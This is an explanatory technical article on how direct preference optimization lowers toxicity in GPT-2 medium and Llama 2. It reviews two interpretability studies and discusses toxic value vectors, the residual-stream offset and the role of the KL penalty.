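# How DPO reduces toxicity inside language models: are toxic representations removed or bypassed?

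## What is DPO, and how is toxicity located inside a language model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred, to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then optimizes the language model against that reward. DPO can be used to make a model less toxic. The working definition of toxicity comes from comment moderation, where Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

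Language models learn toxic language from the web text they train on. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman et al. (2020) sampled 25 continuations per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). At least one of the 25 was toxic for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic prompts.

DPO lowers the toxicity of a model's output, but the output alone does not show how. Training might destroy whatever produces the toxic text, or leave it in place and stop it from being triggered. The difference matters if the concern is that the behaviour could come back. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium and Meta's Llama 2 before and after DPO and concluded that the training bypasses the toxic weights. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined four models and judged that explanation incomplete. The two groups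 use mostly the same tools, and much of their disagreement depends on what those tools measure.

### Next-token prediction and the DPO loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

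DPO needs two copies of the model. One, $\pi_\theta$, changes during training. The other, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen as a reference. For any answer, the log-ratio $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ measures how far training has moved it: zero means no change, and +1 means the answer has become $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as before. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, and $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for their log-ratios. The loss on a single pair is then

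$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, with a non-toxic continuation as $y_w$ and a toxic one as $y_l$.

Before training, the two copies of the model are identical, so both log-ratios for a pair of answers are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training raises the log-ratio of the preferred answer to +1 and lowers that of the dispreferred answer to −1, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes $0.1 \times (1 - (-1)) = 0.2$. Since $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.550, the loss falls only to about 0.598, even though the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of $e^2$, or more than seven. For the loss on this pair to fall to 0.1, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 22.5.

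The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the two output distributions have drifted apart. The best possible policy under that objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and both probabilities are for that same answer.

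Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The normalizer $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers and would take far too much computation to evaluate. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they didn't need it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choices, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. The resulting loss uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint is still there, but implicitly, through the reference model.

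The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model ranks the pair. In the worked example, that weight has dropped only from 0.5 to about 0.45, so the pair still affects training almost as strongly as at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

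The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of +1 and −1 give the same loss as −3 and −5, even though both answers have become less likely in the second case. The loss also depends on the model's weights and internal states only through the output probabilities. Removing the parts of the model that produce toxic text and leaving them intact but unused therefore have the same loss if they result in the same probabilities on the training pairs, so we can't predict from the formula which of the two to expect.

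### The residual stream and the MLP layer

GPT-2 and Llama are both transformers. A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector and then passes that vector through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector; each one adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately:

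$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Att}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

This description omits biases and normalization steps. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. GPT-2 medium, the main model Lee and colleagues study, has a 1,024-dimensional residual stream and 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, for a total of 98,304 MLP neurons.

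An MLP neuron consists of two vectors. Its key vector $k_i$ reads the residual stream, and its value vector $v_i$ is the direction the neuron writes back. The layer's output is the sum of all its value vectors, each scaled by an activation $m_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, not the logistic function as before. ReLU returns zero for every negative input, so an inactive neuron writes nothing. GPT-2 instead uses the GeLU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* as $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An input of 2 gives about 1.95, close to ReLU's output of 2, but negative inputs give small negative outputs. For example, −0.5 gives −0.154 and −2 gives −0.046. The minimum is about −0.17, near an input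 of −0.75, and the output rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative.

So a neuron in GPT-2 that has not fired still adds a small, sign-reversed copy of its value vector to the residual stream. Each contribution is negligible, but Yang and colleagues found that 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative activation on average. A small change to one of their value vectors is also reversed and scaled down when it reaches the residual stream, but thousands of such changes can add up.

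Llama models use a gated layer in place of the plain MLP. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) set out several versions of this design, and one of them, SwiGLU, has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). A gated neuron reads the residual stream twice, with two different vectors, and multiplies the results:

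$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

The first factor is the gate, and when it is near zero, it blocks the second. The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by one number, so the same analysis applies. In GPT-2, however, no activation can fall below about −0.17. In a gated layer, the second factor can take any value of either sign, so an open gate can pass a large negative activation and make the neuron write strongly in the direction opposite to its value vector. Yang and colleagues found that about half the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B have negative activations on average. They attribute this to the smooth activation functions, but in gated models the linear factor is probably the larger cause, since one would expect an even split from a quantity that is positive as often as negative.

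### Reading a value vector through the vocabulary

A value vector is a list of 1,024 numbers and tells a human reader nothing. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found a way to translate it. The model converts its final residual stream into token scores with dot products, and dot products are additive, so the same conversion works on any single piece of the sum. If $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$, then adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream changes the token's probability like this:

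$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is a static score that depends only on the model's parameters, and sorting the vocabulary by it shows which tokens the neuron promotes. The activation $m_i$ changes with the input. Suppose a neuron's static score for some swear word is 2. When the activation is 3, the neuron multiplies the word's weight in the softmax by $e^6$, about 400. When the activation is −0.15, the factor is $e^{-0.3}$, about 0.74, so the neuron slightly reduces the word's weight. A value vector can therefore point toward toxic vocabulary but seldom have any toxic effect, because its neuron rarely activates strongly.

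Geva and colleagues tested how often the translation yields something meaningful. They took ten random value vectors from each layer of the small, 12-layer GPT-2 and had graduate students in language processing look for patterns among the top 30 tokens of each. One vector favoured drinks, such as coffee, tea and soda. The students could assign 37% of the top tokens to some concept, well above the 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. Still, nearly two thirds of the top tokens fitted no concept they could name. Geva and colleagues note that the students worked without context and probably missed some patterns. They add that value vectors may produce meanings in combination that none of them has alone, which reading the vectors one at a time would miss.

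In the same study, Geva and colleagues made an early attempt to control toxicity at this level. They picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 that favoured safe and polite words and fixed their activations at 3, a high value. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The size of the reduction depended on which vectors were chosen. When an automatic scorer chose the ten, the share fell only to 52.7%.

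### How Lee and colleagues found the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues looked for toxic vectors, rather than the polite ones that Geva and colleagues had amplified. They began with a probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. They used 561,808 comments from the Jigsaw toxic comment dataset, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, they ran GPT-2 medium and averaged the last-layer residual stream over all tokens. They then trained a single weight vector, $W_{\text{Toxic}}$, to predict the label from that average. The probe classified 94% of the comments correctly on the tenth of the data they had held out.

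The probe's accuracy depends on the mix of labels. If nine comments in ten were harmless, a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score 90%. Even a perfect probe would show only that the residual stream contains information about toxicity, not that the model uses it when generating text. But the probe does provide a direction in the same 1,024-dimensional space as the value vectors, so the two can be compared.

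Lee and colleagues therefore computed the cosine similarity between $W_{\text{Toxic}}$ and the model's value vectors and kept the 128 most similar, about 0.13% of the total. Other cut-offs gave similar results. The words these vectors promote support the choice. The vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes common swear words and words for rubbish. One in layer 12 promotes words for arrogance and hypocrisy, another in layer 16 words of moral condemnation, and a second one in layer 19 sexual terms. Some of these words are plainly abusive, but others only express strong disapproval and could also appear in a newspaper editorial.

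Since many of the 128 vectors overlap, Lee and colleagues stacked them into a 128 × 1,024 matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The first direction corresponds mostly to swear words and insults, and the next two to sexual vocabulary. The third has a marked slant towards women, which they attribute to the dataset and the model.

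Ranking by cosine similarity takes into account only the direction of a neuron's value vector, not how often, how strongly or with what sign the neuron fires. When Yang and colleagues plotted the 100 neurons closest to their own probe in GPT-2 medium, most had weakly negative average activations even before DPO, which means that on average they push very slightly away from toxic words. These averages may hide brief spikes, since a neuron can stay nearly inactive for most of a sentence and fire strongly just before a swear word. Still, the label "toxic neuron" describes what a neuron would promote if it fired, not how much toxicity it actually causes.

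### The prompts and the two scorers

Testing whether these vectors affect behaviour requires prompts that bring out toxic text and a way to score the result. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. Both toxicity studies use a "challenge" subset, built from prompts on which each of five models had produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. The original paper reports 1,225 of these prompts; Lee and Yang and their colleagues use 1,199. Many are toxic themselves, while others are innocent but lead towards a vulgar idiom, such as a sentence that breaks off after "full of". Because GPT-2 was one of the five models, its toxicity on this subset is close to a worst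 case and is a poor guide to its everyday output.

Lee and colleagues scored the continuations with Perspective API, an online service built for comment moderation that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgments on 100 texts written by people and 100 generated by GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the human texts and 80% on the generated ones, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The scorer is therefore noticeably worse on generated text, which is what these experiments use it for. It also overrates toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in African American English, partly because such detectors rely heavily on individual words.

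That last weakness matters here because the vectors in question read out as lists of swear words. An intervention that makes those words rarer will lower the toxicity score if the scorer relies on them, but both the intervention and the scorer could miss hostility expressed in polite language.

Yang and colleagues used a different scorer, Detoxify, a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify toxic text. On the same 1,199 prompts, unmodified GPT-2 medium averages 0.545 with Detoxify and 0.453 with Perspective, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly. Only changes measured with the same scorer mean much. Researchers will soon be unable to score new text with Perspective to compare it with the old results, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye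 Bye Perspective API*, describe the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and document how dependent research had become on it.

### Subtracting toxicity at the last layer

The causal test itself is simple. While GPT-2 medium generates text, Lee and colleagues subtract a multiple of one toxic vector from the residual stream at the last layer:

$$x^{L-1} \leftarrow x^{L-1} - \alpha W$$

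$W$ can be the probe, a single toxic value vector, or the first singular vector. Too large a strength $\alpha$ would ruin the text, so they tuned it until the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly matched that of the model after DPO. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, and lower is better. They ran the same test on Llama 2.

| Vector subtracted | GPT-2 toxicity | GPT-2 perplexity | Llama 2 toxicity | Llama 2 perplexity |
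|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.10 |
| Probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.256 | 6.52 |
| One value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.171 | 6.52 |
| First singular vector | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.246 | 6.50 |

In GPT-2, subtracting the probe reduces measured toxicity by 46%, compared with 33% for the single value vector and 41% for the first singular vector. DPO reaches a toxicity score of 0.208 at a similar perplexity. For example, given the prompt "Holy", the unmodified model's top prediction is a swear word, but subtracting the layer-19 vector changes it to "Cow".

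The test shows that a direction Lee and colleagues found by classifying other people's comments also influences what the model itself writes, which the probe had not shown. One of the vectors is a row of the model's weights, so the test links that influence to a part of the model that researchers can examine again after training.

Reducing toxicity by subtracting $\alpha W$ at the last layer is much weaker evidence about where toxicity is stored. Almost all of the model's computation is finished by then. Apart from a final normalization, the subtraction lowers the score of each token $w$ by $\alpha\, e_w \cdot W$, which amounts to penalizing a fixed list of words. Something similar can be done without looking inside the model. Gehman and colleagues learned a toxicity value for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary and used it to shift the output scores towards harmless tokens. On toxic prompts,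 the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 88% to 80%. This effect is modest, and it was measured differently and on a broader set of prompts, but nobody would conclude from it that toxicity is stored in the output scores.

The subtraction takes away the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 at every token, whether or not the neuron has fired. Its strength is set by $\alpha$ instead of the neuron's own activation, and it happens several layers after the neuron writes. This is different from switching off the neuron, and it also takes away the contribution of other neurons that write in the same direction. The drop from 0.453 to 0.305 therefore measures the importance of the direction, and the neuron's own share of that drop could be large or tiny.

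The results also lack a control that subtracts a random direction and raises perplexity by the same amount, which would show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from disturbing the model at all. The drop also depends on how strongly the probe is subtracted. When Yang and colleagues repeated the subtraction on GPT-2 medium with their own probe and scorer, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.310 at $\alpha = 30$ and to 0.250 at $\alpha = 40$, where text quality was worse still. Lee and colleagues regard the probe as an aggregate of all the relevant signals, and subtracting it works best in GPT-2, but in Llama 2 subtracting a single value vector works much better. Perhaps the probe is a poorer summary in Llama 2, or toxicity spans several directions, a possibility that Yang and colleagues raise about their own probe.

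### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what particular neurons contribute by replacing only their activations with values copied from another model or run. Yang and colleagues run the DPO-trained model on the 1,199 prompts, generate 20 tokens for each, and record the mean activation of every neuron. Then they fix a chosen set of neurons in the original model at those means, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and score the generated text.

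Unlike the subtraction, patching acts in the neuron's own layer and uses its actual activation after DPO, so all later layers can respond. The result can also be expressed as a share of DPO's total effect. If the original model scored 0.50, the DPO model 0.20 and the patched model 0.44, the chosen neurons would account for 0.06 of the 0.30 drop, or 20%. The shares for separate groups of neurons need not add up to 100%, because the output of earlier neurons affects neurons in later layers.

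Replacing a neuron's activations with their post-DPO mean gives it a constant output, even if it is normally quiet on most tokens and fires strongly on a few. The patch therefore changes both the neuron's average level, which DPO may have shifted, and its ability to respond to the text, which DPO may have left alone. Patching in the original model's own mean would separate these two effects. Putting post-DPO activations into the original model tests whether changing those neurons is enough to lower toxicity. Testing whether DPO needs that change would require copying the original activations into the trained model.

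## What changes inside the model when DPO makes it less toxic?

After DPO, GPT-2 medium produces much less toxic text, though almost none of its weights change much. The toxic neurons keep nearly the same key and value vectors but fire less. Lee and colleagues traced this drop in activation to a small, consistent shift in the residual stream that builds up over the earlier layers.

### The training run

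Lee and colleagues built 24,576 training pairs from sentences in Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each sentence, they had GPT-2 generate two continuations. The non-toxic one is GPT-2's greedy output, produced by always picking the most probable next token. For the toxic one, they used PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a method that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019. During generation, PPLM shifts the model's activations in the direction that raises a classifier's score. Lee and colleagues used the toxicity probe as the classifier.

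Lee and colleagues trained with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of four pairs and the RMSprop optimizer. They stopped once the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved, after about 6,700 pairs (27% of the data, or roughly 1,675 updates). Their January 2024 preprint, which covers only GPT-2, puts the stopping point at about 6,000 pairs. They added Llama 2 for the version at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year.

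| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium before DPO | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 medium after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| Llama 2 7B before DPO | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B after DPO | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 |

DPO reduced toxicity by 54% in GPT-2 and by 62% in Llama 2. F1 measures how many words a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the real continuation. It held steady in GPT-2 but dropped noticeably in Llama 2, the larger model.

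The training prompts are encyclopedia sentences, while many of the test prompts are vulgar. The model therefore can't have learned to be less toxic on each prompt separately. Whatever DPO changed also affects text quite unlike the training data.

The design is somewhat circular, though, because Lee and colleagues used the probe both to generate the toxic continuations and to identify the toxic neurons. DPO then lowered the probability of text that the probe had helped generate, so it is not very surprising that neurons aligned with the probe became less active. The drop in toxicity is more reliable evidence because it was measured with Perspective API, which had no part in making the pairs. Yang and colleagues also trained on 24,576 pairs built the same way, so the agreement between the two groups doesn't show that the findings hold for other kinds of preference data.

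For three hand-picked prompts in the paper, GPT-2's top prediction before DPO was the same swear word. After DPO, the word was still the third most likely continuation for two of the prompts and the fourth for "Holy", where "cow" became the most likely.

Lee and colleagues also followed that swear word through the network, using 295 prompts after which the original model had predicted it as the next token. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to token probabilities after every attention and MLP step. The steps that raised the word's probability most were all MLP layers, and the rise was far smaller in the trained model. This is a good reason to look for the change around the MLP layers, although it covers only one word.

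### The weights stay almost the same and the toxic neurons fire less

Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after DPO and found that every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. This includes the toxic neurons' key and value vectors, the attention heads, and the token embeddings. They also report an average "norm difference" below $10^{-5}$, except in GPT-2's unembedding layer, where it was below $10^{-3}$.

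A cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so a vector could move sideways by 14% of its length and still have that similarity to the original. It's unclear what the norm difference measures, though it looks much stricter. RMSprop rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a typical update moves a weight by about the learning rate. A single update to all 1,024 entries of a value vector would then move the vector by about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, already more than the reported figure for the whole run. The figure is probably the difference between the lengths of the old and new vectors, or an average over individual weights. If it is a difference in lengths, it doesn't detect rotation.

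The activations changed more visibly than the weights. Lee and colleagues ran both models on the 1,199 challenge prompts, generated 20 tokens for each, and averaged the activations of the toxic neurons. They plot five of the neurons closest to the probe, from layers 12, 13, 16, 18 and 19, and these became less active after DPO. Since the neurons' weights had hardly changed, they looked for the cause in the neurons' inputs.

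### The offset

Lee and colleagues call the set of residual streams that trigger a neuron its activation region:

$$\gamma(k) = \{\, g : \sigma(k \cdot g) > 0 \,\}$$

With the GeLU, this is the half of the space where $k \cdot g$ is positive. A model can leave the region without any change to the neuron if the residual stream moves across the boundary. To measure that movement, they ran the same prompt through both models and took the difference just before the MLP of layer $\ell$:

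$$\delta^{\ell} = x^{\ell}_{\text{DPO}} - x^{\ell}_{\text{GPT-2}}$$

The average of this difference over prompts is the offset. If $k$ is the original key vector and $k'$ the trained one, the neuron's input changes by

$$k' \cdot x_{\text{DPO}} - k \cdot x_{\text{GPT-2}} = k \cdot \delta + (k' - k) \cdot x_{\text{DPO}}$$

The first term is the effect of the offset, and the second is the effect of the change in the key vector. Suppose the key vector stays the same and the neuron's input was 2, which gives an activation of 1.95. An offset with $k \cdot \delta = -2.5$ lowers the input to −0.5 and the activation to −0.154. The neuron now slightly suppresses the toxic words it used to promote, even though none of its weights have changed.

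Lee and colleagues illustrate the shift by plotting residual streams from both models at layer 19, where neuron 770 is one of the most toxic. The horizontal axis is the offset, and the vertical axis is the direction in which the residual streams vary most. Dotted lines join the two models' points for the same prompt, and colour shows how strongly neuron 770 fires. After DPO, the points move consistently along the horizontal axis, and far fewer activate the neuron. Similar plots for layers 12, 13 and 18, each with its own toxic neuron, show the same pattern.

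The axis is the average of one cloud of points minus the average of the other, so the clouds are separated along it by construction. The informative findings are that individual prompts all move in much the same way and that this movement coincides with the neuron ceasing to activate, since the choice of axis guarantees neither.

The plot also shows that these neurons activate in spikes. Its top colour band is for activations above 15, while the toxic neurons' mean activations are on the order of 0.1, so neuron 770 is evidently quiet on most tokens and fires very strongly on a few.

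The plot is weaker evidence for what causes the drop in activation. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the offset, the term $k \cdot \delta$, but they didn't report the size of the other term, which multiplies the change in the key vector by the entire residual stream. That change is tiny, but a small rotation of $k$ could matter if the residual stream is long and points consistently one way. The offset explanation is plausible, and a direct test would put the old key vectors back into the trained model and check whether neuron 770's activation stays low.

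### Why the earlier value vectors move the "wrong" way

The offset at layer 19 has to come from earlier layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues therefore computed the cosine similarity between the offset and the change in every value vector before layer 19. To their surprise, most of the value vectors had moved against the offset, and the pattern was stronger in layers closer to 19. They found the same when they repeated the analysis for layers 12, 14, 16 and 18.

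The explanation is that most of these neurons have negative activations. If a neuron's value vector changes by $\Delta v_i$ and its activation by $\Delta m_i$, its contribution $m_i v_i$ changes by

$$m_i\,\Delta v_i + \Delta m_i\,(v_i + \Delta v_i)$$

When $m_i$ is slightly negative, the first term points opposite to $\Delta v_i$, so a value vector that shifts against the offset pushes the residual stream in the offset's direction.

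The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 70,000 earlier neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by a small distance $\varepsilon$ against the offset. Each neuron then adds $(-0.05) \times (-\varepsilon) = 0.05\varepsilon$ along the offset. Together they add

$$70{,}000 \times 0.05\,\varepsilon = 3{,}500\,\varepsilon$$

No value vector has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, but the residual stream has moved by $3{,}500\varepsilon$. The number of neurons is realistic, since GPT-2 medium has 77,824 MLP neurons in the 19 layers before layer 19, and most neurons in the model have negative activations on average. However, real value vectors would not all move in exactly the same direction, and any scatter would make the sum smaller. Neurons with positive activations whose value vectors moved the same way would also subtract from it.

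The sign is less surprising once one looks at how gradient descent changes a value vector. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, so that moving the stream along $-g$ lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for the value vector is $m_i g$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of plain gradient descent on one token gives

$$\Delta v_i = -\eta\, m_i\, g, \qquad m_i\,\Delta v_i = -\eta\, m_i^2\, g$$

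Because the activation is squared, every neuron's contribution moves in the helpful direction, $-g$, whether its activation is positive or negative. But if the activation is negative, the value vector has to move along $+g$ to achieve this. So in any network where most neurons have slightly negative activations, gradient descent should produce the reversal that Lee and colleagues saw, without any special strategy for avoiding toxicity.

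The choice of optimizer may explain why so many weak neurons contribute. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron's contribution grows with the square of its activation, so a neuron at 1 contributes 400 times as much as one at −0.05. RMSprop evens out the step sizes, so the contribution grows roughly with the size of the activation and the ratio is only about 20. Suppose we add 1,000 neurons with an activation of 1 to the 70,000 weak ones in the illustration. In units of one strong neuron's contribution, the strong neurons contribute 1,000 under either optimizer, while the weak ones contribute 175 under plain gradient descent and 3,500 under RMSprop. Both toxicity studies used RMSprop, which may account for some of the change's "distributed" character, but nobody has repeated the experiment with another optimizer.

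If thousands of inactive neurons stay near the same small negative value whatever the input, their changes add up to nearly the same vector on every prompt. Together they act like a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to every token. This would explain the parallel shifts in the layer-19 plot. In the preprint, Lee and colleagues asked whether training only the bias terms could reproduce the effect but left the question open.

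Their analysis shows which direction the value vectors moved, but not how much of the offset they supply. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and changes in activations (the second term in the expression above) may matter as much as changes in value vectors. To measure the value vectors' share, one could restore only the value vectors in earlier layers to their pre-DPO values and see how much of the offset remains.

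### Llama 2 gives a different result

In Llama 2, Lee and colleagues again found that DPO barely changed the weights and reduced toxic activations, but they found no comparable shift in the earlier value vectors. Instead, they describe the toxic neurons as "turned off" by the gated layer. In their plots of three of the most toxic neurons, in layers 15, 19 and 24, the averages of both the gate, $\sigma(k_i \cdot x)$, and the linear factor, $w_i \cdot x$, were lower after DPO.

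Because the two factors are multiplied, moderate reductions in each can have a large combined effect. In another illustrative example, if the gate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the linear factor from 0.5 to 0.25, the activation falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a quarter of what it was. The averages in the plot can't be multiplied this way, because the two factors may be high on different tokens.

"Turned off by the gate" describes where the reduction appears but not what causes it. The gate depends on a weight vector and the residual stream. If the weight vector has barely changed, then either the residual stream has shifted, as in GPT-2, or the small change in the weights is enough to cause the reduction. A change upstream of the toxic neurons is therefore likely in Llama 2 as well.

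Lee and colleagues' result shows that Llama 2's earlier layers lack the one-sided movement seen in GPT-2, but this doesn't rule out a distributed shift. In GPT-2, most activations are negative, so the value vectors mostly move against the offset and the histogram of cosine similarities leans to one side. If Llama 2 has the same even split between negative and positive activations as Llama-3.1-8B, about half of its value vectors would have to move against the offset and half along it to push the residual stream in the same direction. The histogram would then look symmetrical even if every neuron contributed. To detect such a contribution, one would multiply each value vector's change by the sign of its activation before comparing it with the offset.

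### Does the KL penalty keep the changes small?

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the changes are small and spread over all layers because of the KL-divergence term in preference training, which they say discourages each weight from moving too far. They contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks the term and, according to another group, produces localized "wrappers" in late layers. Yang and colleagues found that value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in all four of their models, and they also say this is "likely" due to KL regularization.

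KL divergence compares output distributions and doesn't involve the weights. If you swap two neurons in the same MLP layer, moving their key and value vectors together, the weights in those two positions are different, but the layer's output is a sum, so it stays the same and the KL divergence is zero. Conversely, a tiny change to thousands of weights can alter the output a great deal, as the toxicity results show. A KL penalty can keep weights close to their starting point only indirectly, by reducing how much the output needs to change.

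Neither group tested the hypothesis by varying the penalty. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, to 0.1 and report no other value. Yang and colleagues used the same $\beta$ and added an explicit KL term, whose coefficient they tuned for each model, between 0.02 and 0.1, to preserve perplexity and F1. They don't report how the models' weights would have changed without this term. Their learning rate was also ten times higher, at $10^{-5}$, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of either change.

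The learning rate and the early stop are enough to explain the cosine similarity in Lee and colleagues' run. With about 1,675 updates of typical size $10^{-6}$, a weight moves by at most about 0.0017 if every update pushes it in the same direction, and by about 0.00004 if the directions are random. If weights have a typical size of 0.1, for illustration, even the larger movement changes them by only 1.7% and keeps the cosine similarity above 0.9998. A figure above 0.99 is therefore expected even without a penalty.

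Changing $\beta$ might not have affected the size of the early updates. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$ at the start of training, but RMSprop divides by the gradient's recent size, which would largely cancel a fivefold increase. $\beta$ matters later because a larger value makes the loss level off at a smaller gap between the two answers. It could therefore influence when training stops, which is different from restraining each weight.

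The closest thing to a direct test comes from outside the toxicity literature. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured what fraction of a model's weights stays the same during preference training and reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, left 69.8% of the weights unchanged in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with KL regularization and 68.8% without it. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and hence no KL term, left 86.5% unchanged in a public Llama 3 model.

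A KL term isn't sufficient either. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in a model that had first been fine-tuned on similar data, but only about 7% in models that had not. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main factor is how close the training text is to what the model would already write, and that the number of updates also matters. The toxicity pairs of Lee and colleagues favour small changes by that criterion, because the preferred continuation is exactly what GPT-2 would have written and the dispreferred one comes from GPT-2 with its activations shifted.

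Like the size of the changes, their spread over layers doesn't seem to depend on KL regularization. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread evenly over almost all layers and weight matrices, both with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method they ran without a KL term.

These results count against the KL explanation, but they don't refute it for toxicity. The fraction of weights left unchanged doesn't determine the cosine similarity between the weights before and after training. A model could change every weight by a minute amount and keep a cosine of 0.9999, or change a few weights so drastically that the cosine falls. Many of the comparisons also use public models whose training differed in other ways, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge.

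Numerical precision complicates the measure further. Many large models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. An update of $10^{-6}$ to a weight of that size is lost to rounding, although the optimizer may keep a more precise copy in which such updates accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that the underlying change can be nearly dense while the stored weights look mostly untouched. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calls the learning rate the primary factor, because it determines which updates are large enough to change the stored weights. In its GRPO experiments, learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ destabilized training, so most weights appear unchanged at the learning rates that are usable.

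*The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives KL a larger role. It argues that rounding amplifies an existing bias and makes it visible, and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers KL-constrained updates away from the model's dominant directions. All three papers study reinforcement learning, mostly for reasoning tasks, so they apply to a short DPO run on GPT-2 only by analogy.

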